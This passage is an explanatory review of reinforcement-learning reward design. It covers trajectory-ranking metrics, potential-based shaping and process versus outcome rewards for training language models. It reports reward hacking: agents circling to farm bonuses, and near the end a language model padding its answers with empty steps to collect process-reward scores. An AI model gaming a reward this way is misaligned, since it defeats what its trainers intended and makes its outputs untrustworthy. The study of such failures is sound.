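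*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses such preferences to score a reward function. A person first ranks several trajectories. The ranking can also include gambles, such as a 90 per cent chance of one trajectory and a 10 per cent chance of another. The researchers then rank the same items by their expected return under the reward function. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how well the two rankings agree. Among the pairs that the person compared, P is the number that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

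Their example uses the familiar outcomes of a safe trip, a parked car and a crash, and adds a gamble between the safe trip and the crash:

| Item | Expected return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, the gamble against the parked car, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The full formula also handles ties:

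σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. If the reward function had tied the gamble and the parked car instead of reversing them, the coefficient would have been 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

This reward function has a coefficient of 0.67 even though it ranks driving with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however much harm the reversal does. In the two-room example, the faulty reward reverses one of the three pairs of policies, which gives a coefficient of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The coefficient alone doesn't show that the reversed pair includes the best policy, or how much the mistake reduces return.

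### Changes that leave the coefficient alone

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, if trajectories never end, two kinds of change to a reward function do not affect its coefficient. One is to multiply every reward by a positive number and add a constant β. The constant adds β/(1 − γ) to the return of every trajectory, so the order stays the same. If episodes end at different times, the order can change, because a positive constant favours longer episodes.

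The other change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Along an endless trajectory these additions cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If both items in a pair have the same distribution of starting states, their returns shift by the same amount and they keep their order, but if the distributions differ, some choice of potential will reverse them. In the two rooms, an agent that starts in room 0, goes to room 1 and stays has a return of 2 under the true reward, while one that starts in room 1 and shuttles between the rooms has a return of 0.67. With a potential of 2 in room 0 and 0 in room 1, the shaped returns are 0 and 0.67, so the worse behaviour ranks higher.

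Their own test task, Hungry-Thirsty, departs slightly from these conditions because its episodes stop after 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, shaping therefore adds 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of the final state's potential to the return. This could reverse close rankings even when all trajectories start in the same state.

The coefficient can also compare two reward functions by using the returns of one in place of a human ranking. This resembles the simpler practice of correlating the two functions' episode returns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare the rewards learned by five methods with each environment's reference reward. The paper's own method scored highest on simulated walking (0.72) and standing (0.63). On running, it scored 0.60, while the best method scored 0.88.

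### Practitioners with and without the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Most of the rewards came from the designers in the earlier study. Each participant worked under three conditions. In all three, they could see each reward's list of numbers and a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. One condition provided nothing else, another added each reward's coefficient, and a third added both the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward avoided hunger better than agents trained on the alternative.

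With the lists alone, participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93 per cent, and adding the chart as well raised it to 95 per cent. Average reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the lists alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and chart. Average time also fell, from 661 seconds to 334 and 393 respectively, but these differences were not statistically significant, and the times exclude the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

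The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the true goal, which also decided which choices were correct. The two rewards in each pair also tended to differ widely in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, while those trained on the better one averaged at least 29. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient well when the ranking behind it is right, and that many of them struggle to spot a very bad reward without it.

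Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to write a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a pad, by setting eight weights for factors such as distance, tilt, fuel use and crashing. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by judging 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 participants saw the returns that their weights gave the clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

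Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but there were very few participants. In the group without the coefficient, the agent trained on one reward landed on the pad 99 per cent of the time, and those trained on the other four never did. Tuning was still slow, with participants changing their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

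### Training a reward to agree

To avoid this manual work, the same researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. The original is awkward to train on because it changes only when a pair switches order, so small improvements to a reward usually make no difference to it. Soft-TAC replaces the all-or-nothing count with a smooth one. For each pair, let ΔG be the first trajectory's return minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The quantity to minimise is

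loss = 1 − average of y tanh(αΔG)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. At α = 1, a pair in the right order with a difference of 2 contributes a loss of 0.04, and one in the wrong order contributes 1.96. As α grows, the average approaches the original coefficient for preferences without ties.

Cross-entropy, the usual objective for learning a reward from preferences, corrects large errors much more strongly than Soft-TAC does. If the reward puts a pair in the wrong order by 5, cross-entropy pushes to correct it with a strength of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. Soft-TAC at α = 1 pushes with a strength of about 0.0002, so training barely corrects the pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. This helps if those preferences were mistakes, but if they were sound and the reward was wrong, training would ignore the most important evidence.

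The researchers prove that, in the limit of infinite α, mislabelled preferences do not change which reward is best, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. Their experiments use α = 1, which the proof doesn't cover.

The results are mixed. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two methods were about equal, and agents trained with either earned less than half the return of agents trained on the reference reward. The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo, where both methods used 1,429 preferences for faster laps to learn how much weight to give progress along the track. Agents trained with Soft-TAC's weight of 7.0 averaged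 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy's weight of 0.5 and 276 for the game's default reward.

### Preferences over imagined trajectories

All these methods need trajectories for people to compare, and in some settings producing them is expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, propose using imagined trajectories instead. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first jointly produce a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic policy, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. An imagined trajectory is a total for each feature, drawn at random from a plausible range. The method repeatedly selects two imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features and on which the candidate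 rewards disagree most, collects a judgment of which is better, and adjusts the feature weights to fit the judgments.

The researchers use the coefficient only after the reward has been learned, to check it against a known true reward on 500 real trajectories. Their three simulations, of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, come from the study by Pan and colleagues. With 2,000 simulated preferences, the learned rewards scored 0.73 and 0.94 for two pandemic goals, and 0.74 and 0.71 for two insulin goals. These scores may be inflated, because the researchers simulated preferences between imagined trajectories using a model fitted to the true reward's ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the final check.

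A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model state the preferences, based on a description that a careful stakeholder might write. For an insulin goal that puts health first, the learned reward scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. The learned reward did better in most cases, but worse for one of the traffic goals.

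### What to rank, and who ranks it

The coefficient's main advantage is that it needs no true reward. It also asks people to judge whole trajectories, which may suit them better than setting numbers for single states. But it can detect only errors that affect the items they rank. Suppose the designer in the driving example lowers the return for a crash from −50 to −100. The gamble's expected return is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is below parking, and the coefficient rises to 1. A gamble with a 5 per cent chance of a crash would still have an expected return of 4.5, above parking, but the coefficient doesn't reflect this because nobody ranked that gamble.

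Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour, for example from agents at different stages of training. In Hungry-Thirsty, they scored 54 reward functions using both small samples and a set of 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for samples of 25. This suggests that a small sample can give similar results to a large one from the same source, but even 1,200 trajectories can miss a behaviour that no agent has yet discovered. For example, agents trained on the Roach driving reward learned to wait through green lights, which a designer would probably not have thought to include in a ranking beforehand.

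In the Lunar Lander study, a higher coefficient did not always mean better results. One participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while others with 0.64 and 0.62 succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. A reward with 0.73 succeeded on only 17 per cent of landings. It gave points only for a safe landing, so the agents may rarely have found the reward, or they may have landed safely away from the pad. The coefficient can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't measure how easily an algorithm learns from a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on their learned rewards, because of the cost, so it is also unclear whether their high coefficients would translate into good policies.

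The ranking itself may also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. A manager who ranks cautious driving first in a meeting, but would complain about every late delivery, would produce a high coefficient for a reward that the company doesn't want. Honest people can also misjudge, especially when weighing a small chance of a crash against a delay that is certain. The experiments barely test this. The ranking in the Hungry-Thirsty study came from a formula, and one of the researchers provided the preferences in the Lunar Lander tuning study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human judges, and leave open whether people can sensibly compare imagined trajectories, some of which could never happen.

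## Sparse and intermediate rewards: the circling bicycle and the shaping theorem

One participant in the Lunar Lander study wrote a reward that gave points only for a safe landing. This is a sparse reward, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. Sparse rewards are easy to state, because the designer only has to recognise success, but they are hard to learn from. Müller and Kudenko (2026) give two reasons in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Every failed trajectory has the same return, so the agent has no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. Once it succeeds, it still has to work out which of its actions mattered.

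The time to a first success depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. Suppose the agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, n rooms from the goal, and moves left or right at random. If a wrong move sets it back only one room, and a move into the end wall leaves it where it is, the agent needs n(n + 1) moves on average. That is 110 moves for ten rooms and 10,100 for a hundred.

Now suppose any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. To reach room n, it must first reach room n − 1 and then guess correctly once more, and half of those guesses fail. The agent therefore needs an average of T(n) = 2(T(n − 1) + 1) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 moves. Ten rooms take 2,046 moves, twenty take about 2.1 million, and fifty take about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the agent instead received a reward for each correct move and learned from it at once, it would make about one mistake per room and could cross twenty rooms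 in a few hundred moves.

This is the appeal of intermediate rewards. They also give the agent something to earn other than success.

### The bicycle, the boat and the brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the target and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

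Suppose the target is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns a bonus of 1 for each metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the target earns 1,000. A lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the target and then takes it 60 metres back, so each lap earns about 60. Without discounting, 17 laps earn more than the whole journey, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

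The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) also went in circles. Most people think the aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

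DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which is reasonable if the true reward is for finishing the race. But OpenAI's agent had no separate reward for finishing, so hitting targets was its whole task. A safer form of bonus would not have fixed this unless the designers also added a reward for finishing.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm with nine joints to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Agents rewarded only for success could learn to grasp a brick, or to stack one already in the gripper, but they made no progress on the full task. The chances of finding each part by random movement multiply, so if one episode in 1,000 produced a grasp and one grasp in 1,000 led to a stack, only one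 episode in a million would produce both.

The researchers therefore added rewards for the stages of the task:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When rewarded only for grasping and stacking, the agents learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made them learn to grasp much faster, but they learned to stack only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second one. The resulting policy succeeded in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

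Earlier versions of these rewards failed in ways the researchers had not expected. One agent grasped the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. Another flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. A third held the brick but did not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

Under the values in the table, holding the brick forever would be a mistake. If the agent goes without reward for ten steps while it places the brick, it loses 2.5, but it then earns 0.75 more per step than it would by holding on and recovers the loss in four steps. If the earlier values were similar, stacking was still optimal, but the agent had to lose reward before it could discover the gain. This resembles the pits in Jueng's grid, where a reward left the best policy unchanged but made a worse one easier to learn.

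### The theorem

The circling bicycle and boat both collected a bonus on the way round a loop and gave nothing back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this. They are the potential-based ones, in which the potential Φ might measure a state's closeness to the goal:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. By the shaping theorem, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R, for any environment and any potential.

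To prove it, add up the bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The first term on each line cancels the last term on the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the trajectory continues. The shaped return is therefore

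G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy loses the same amount on average. The cancellation happens within each trajectory, so it also holds when the policy or the environment is random.

This also proves that shaping doesn't change the differences between policies' returns, so the ranking of all policies and the regret of each one stay the same. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore just as close to optimal under the original.

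Klassen shows the difference on a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step earns −1, except the last, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. With a plain bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back earns −4. A round trip then earns −2, as it did before shaping.

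### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes which policies are optimal for some combination of environment and true reward.

The reason is that a potential-based bonus does not depend on the route. Let F(x, y) be the bonus for moving from x to y, and let z be a final state with no further bonuses and a potential of zero. The agent can go from x straight to z, or it can go through y. For a potential-based bonus, the two routes always earn the same discounted total:

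F(x, z) = F(x, y) + γF(y, z).

Now suppose the total bonus is larger on the route through y than on the direct route, by some amount Δ. We can build an environment in which these two routes are the agent's only choices and the true reward is higher on the direct route by Δ/2. The agent should take the direct route, but under the combined reward the route through y is better by Δ/2. If the direct route has the larger bonus, the same construction works with the routes exchanged.

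If the two totals agree for every x and y, the bonus is potential-based, with Φ(x) = −F(x, z). Substituting this into the equation gives F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x). A bonus that also depends on the action fails in the same way when two actions lead to the same state but earn different bonuses. The true reward can favour the action with the smaller bonus by half the difference, and adding the bonuses then makes the worse action score higher.

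The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in particular environments, and a designer who knows exactly how an environment works may be able to choose a safe one. But people usually train an agent because nobody has worked out the environment in that much detail, and potential-based shaping is guaranteed to be safe without that knowledge. The shaping terms in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined did not have that guarantee.

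### Shaping the two rooms

In the two-room example, γ is 0.5 and the true reward is 1 whenever the next room is room 1. Suppose a designer adds a plain bonus b for each move from room 0 to room 1. An agent that goes to room 1 and stays collects the bonus once and has a return of 2 + b. An agent that shuttles collects it on every other step, for a return of

4/3 + b(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 4/3 + 4b/3.

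Shuttling has the higher return once b exceeds 2. At b = 3, for example, shuttling returns 5.33 and staying returns 5.

A smaller bonus is safe here, but only because γ is 0.5. In general, the threshold is b = 1/γ, which is 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and 1.01 at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 1.5 would pass a test at γ = 0.5 but make shuttling optimal if someone later raised γ to 0.9.

The designer could instead use a potential of 0 in room 0 and 2 in room 1:

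| Move | True reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 0 to room 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Room 1 to room 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

Shaping adds 1 to the reward for entering room 1 and subtracts 2 for leaving it. From room 0, going to room 1 and staying returns 2, and shuttling returns 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 + … = 1.33. Both returns match those under the true reward because the starting potential is zero. If the agent starts in room 1, its return is 2 lower than under the true reward whatever it does, so staying there is still best.

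Shaping with the same potential would not repair the faulty reward, which is 1 only for the move from room 0 to room 1. Shuttling was optimal under that reward and would remain optimal after shaping. By the theorem, shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, so it also preserves any misspecification.

### When episodes end

If an episode ends after N steps, as in Hungry-Thirsty, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes Grześ's 2017 remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode. This removes the term even when episodes can end in different states or at different times.

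Suppose, for example, that the two-room task ends after one move from room 0, and a designer mistakenly gives room 0 a potential of 4 and room 1 a potential of 0. Moving to room 1 returns 1 + 0 − 4 = −3, while staying returns 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, so staying has the higher shaped return. If the final potential is zero in both rooms, moving still returns −3 but staying returns −4, so moving is correctly ranked above staying.

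The same condition explains why adding a positive constant c to every reward favours longer episodes. Adding c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the terminal state, where the potential should be zero.

Setting the final potential to zero can make reaching the goal look unattractive at first. If the agent enters the goal from a state with a potential of 5 and the goal reward is 1, its total reward for the last step is 1 − 5 = −4. Policies are still ranked correctly because the agent received bonuses on the way, but a learner that considered only this step would avoid it. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system keeps the potential below 0.9 for a goal reward of 1, so the last step always has a positive reward.

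### What shaping does to a learner

The shaping theorem concerns which policies are optimal and does not guarantee that an agent will learn faster. How shaping affects learning speed depends on the learning algorithm.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as changing its initial values. Q-learning keeps a table in which each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, and a second does not but starts with the first learner's table plus Φ(s) in every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, they change every entry by the same amount.

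A single update shows why. The shaped learner adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. The other learner has an extra Φ(s') in its value for the next state, which it multiplies by γ, and an extra Φ(s) in the estimate it subtracts. Both therefore make the same correction, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, and the usual rules for choosing actions, including those that sometimes explore at random, depend only on differences between action values. The two learners therefore behave identically.

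In the two rooms, a potential of 2 in room 1 is therefore equivalent to an initial estimate that the agent will earn 2 from there, which is correct. Suppose the learner replaces its old estimate completely at each update. After one move from room 0 to room 1, an unshaped learner that starts with this estimate values the move at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the true value. If it started from zero, it would value the move at 1 and approach 2 only over many visits.

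The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*(s), the best expected return available from each state. It is 2 in both rooms. Shaping with it gives every correct move a total reward of 0 and every wrong move a total reward of −1, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess at V*.

If the guess sets the starting values too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, as Wiewiora notes. In an environment without randomness, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than it expected, which pushes it to try the others.

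Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the rewards from the environment, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit. The constant cannot change the ranking of policies, but it does change the reward at each step. Suppose a potential rises from 0 to 1 over 200 steps and γ is 0.99. At a potential of 0.8, a step forward receives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.8 = −0.003. A learner whose estimates start at zero would conclude that going forward is worse than the actions it has not tried. If the designer subtracts 1 from every potential, the same step receives 0.007. Standing still now receives 0.002, so going forward is still better by the same margin as before.

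Shaping has a different effect on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. These methods change an action's probability in proportion to the return that followed it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged but can increase the variance of the updates.

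A single choice between two equally likely actions is enough to show this. The right action has a return of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the episode then ends. In a common way of writing such a policy, the update to its one parameter is half the return after the right action and minus half the return after the wrong one:

| Potential of the starting state | Returns (right, wrong) | Updates (right, wrong) | Average update |
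|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 4, 3 | 2, −1.5 | 0.25 |

The potential doesn't change the average update. With a potential of 0.5, the policy's average return, every update equals the average update and the noise disappears. With a potential of −3, the agent gets a large push in the right direction half the time and an almost equally large push in the wrong direction the other half. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down a policy-gradient method, but only by changing the noise in the updates.

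### Experiments on learning speed

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that each attempt to move towards the goal would make about 0.8 steps of progress, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. On a 10 × 10 grid, the starting corner is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They also tried a potential half this size. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. According to Forbes and colleagues, shaping with an estimate of the value function helped the agent learn to reach a series of goals faster.

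These potentials were good because the designers understood the grid. For robot tasks, Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system obtains the potential from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The system gives the model pairs of images from training and a short description of the goal, and the model picks the image closer to success. The system then trains a second network to match these choices and uses that network's output as the potential. It keeps collecting choices during training, so the potential changes, but the guarantee also covers changing potentials.

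The researchers tested the system on seven simulated tasks, such as opening a window and turning on a light, with five training runs for each method. With only the sparse reward, some runs happened to reach the goal and then quickly learned the optimal policy, but many never reached it and scored zero. Shaping sped up learning clearly on five tasks and slightly on the other two. On a button-pressing task, it also beat a detailed hand-written reward that used information unavailable to the agent.

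They also tested adding the learned network's output directly to the sparse reward, without the potential-based form. This did about as well as shaping when the robot opened a window or a microwave. On the tasks with the button, a stove burner and a light switch, it interfered with learning and could lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. The two kinds of bonus differ here in the same way as in the two rooms. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains, a direct bonus rewards the current level of the potential, while a potential-based one rewards improvement. An agent can therefore keep collecting a direct bonus by staying in any state that the network wrongly rates highly.

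The vision-language models were often wrong. Excluding pairs without a preference label, they chose the correct image 59 per cent of the time for the button and 55 per cent for the window. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5 per cent. On four tasks, including these two, the model chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, regardless of which image was in that position. Its accuracy was no better than chance for opening a drawer and a door, the tasks on which shaping helped only slightly.

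To measure the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with correct answers and randomly reversed a chosen share of them. On the door task, with 20 runs at each error rate, the agents learned faster when at least 60 per cent of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, they at first learned more slowly than agents with the sparse reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually did better than those with the sparse reward alone.

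That last result fits the theorem, since even a backwards potential leaves the best policy unchanged. It also suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from the information in the potential. Müller and Kudenko think the changing rewards may make the agent explore more. If so, the small gains on the drawer and door tasks are weak evidence that the model's answers helped.

### Advice that is not a potential

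People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. For example, in a grid with the goal at the bottom right, they might offer a bonus for every move right or down. Dynamic potential-based advice tried to convert any such bonus into a potential while the agent was learning. It was claimed to keep the optimal policy unchanged as long as the potential started at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. The method's potential depends on the action as well as the state. The bonuses cancel except for the potential's current value at the agent's current state and action. That value is zero at the start of training but not later, and it differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they tested only good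 advice, which did speed up learning.

Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding the missing term back when the agent chooses an action. This restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer made learning faster. Their alternative biases the agent towards the advised actions early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with bad advice. Forbes and colleagues point out that this works by removing the advice from part of the training, so someone has to decide how quickly the advice fades.

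Exploration bonuses raise a similar problem, because they often depend on the agent's whole history. One such bonus rewards the agent for visiting places where it cannot predict what will happen, which has led agents to stop in front of a screen of random images. Forbes and colleagues developed a way to convert many of these bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid tasks, the converted bonuses stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases also sped up training.

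Gupta and colleagues instead learn how much weight to give the extra reward. An inner loop trains the policy on a mixture of the main reward and the designer's extra one, and an outer loop adjusts the mixture according to how well the policy does on the main reward alone. If the extra reward is harmful, its weight can fall to zero. Unlike potential-based shaping, this approach can change the direction of policy-gradient updates, but it lacks a guarantee that holds for every extra reward without further training.

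Designers can also make a sparse reward easier to find by changing where episodes start. In another experiment with the robot arm, Popov and colleagues started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks. Some episodes began with the task nearly complete, so the agent often reached the goal by chance. With a reward only for the finished stack, all the agents learned the full task within a million steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. Starting episodes at only two points, with the brick on the table or already in the gripper, was not enough. The method avoids intermediate rewards, but it needs a person or a program that can already demonstrate most of the task.

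## Rewards for each step or for the final answer in training language models

Researchers who train language models to reason face the same choice as the designers of the brick-stacking robot. A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing several steps and then an answer. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it is sparse. A process reward scores every step, usually with a second language model, called a process reward model, that predicts whether each step is correct.

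### Credit in a five-step solution

Suppose a shop sells four boxes of 12 pens at £2 a pen, the stock cost £30, and two owners split the profit. The right answer is £33 each. The model tries the problem twice. One attempt is correct throughout, and the other makes a mistake in the third step. Training makes a step more likely if its reward is above the average of the two attempts, and less likely if it is below. The faulty attempt receives this credit:

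| Step in the faulty attempt | Credit from an outcome reward | Credit from a process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 pens | −0.5 | 0 |
| 48 × 2 = £96 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 96 − 30 = £56 (wrong) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 56 ÷ 2 = £28 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The answer is £28 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The outcome reward is 0 for this attempt and 1 for the other, so every step in this attempt gets 0.5 less than the average, including the two correct ones. The process reward is 1 for each step before the first mistake and 0 from that mistake on, so it shows where the solution went wrong.

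The outcome reward still works with enough attempts. Solutions that begin correctly reach the right answer more often, so correct first steps receive more credit on average. The process reward provides this information sooner, but only if its scores are right.

### From step labels to DeepSeek-R1

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems and found similar rates of wrong answers. But among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4 per cent contained a faulty step when the model had trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for a model trained on step scores. The model trained on step scores had also begun by imitating human-written solutions. Another model that began this way and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7 per cent, so the human solutions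 may explain most of the gap.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a process reward model on human labels for 800,000 solution steps. For each of 500 competition-style problems, the model picked the solution it scored highest from many candidates, and 78.2 per cent of its picks were correct. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

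This was a test of choosing between finished solutions, and the researchers did not train the model that wrote them. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so an extra step could never raise the score. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards, so a model can gain reward by adding steps.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) chose outcome rewards to train a reasoning model called R1-Zero. It checked mathematical answers against the known ones and ran programs on test cases, and it gave a further reward for using the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

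DeepSeek gave three reasons for rejecting process rewards. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels cost too much to collect at scale. Third, the model being trained will learn to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek described process rewards as an unsuccessful attempt, without giving figures, but said its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

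The last objection applies to any learned reward, including one that judges only the final answer. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, where there is no answer to check. It limited them to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last training stage because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Earning reward by adding steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) shows how a model exploits step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. As training continued, some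 steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

Six needless steps at 0.98 each earn 5.88, more than a correct answer earns. The solution to the sequence problem had a return of 146.42, of which at most 5 could have come from the answer, so it must have contained at least 142 steps. The circling bicycle exploited its reward in the same way, by repeatedly collecting a bonus for apparent progress.

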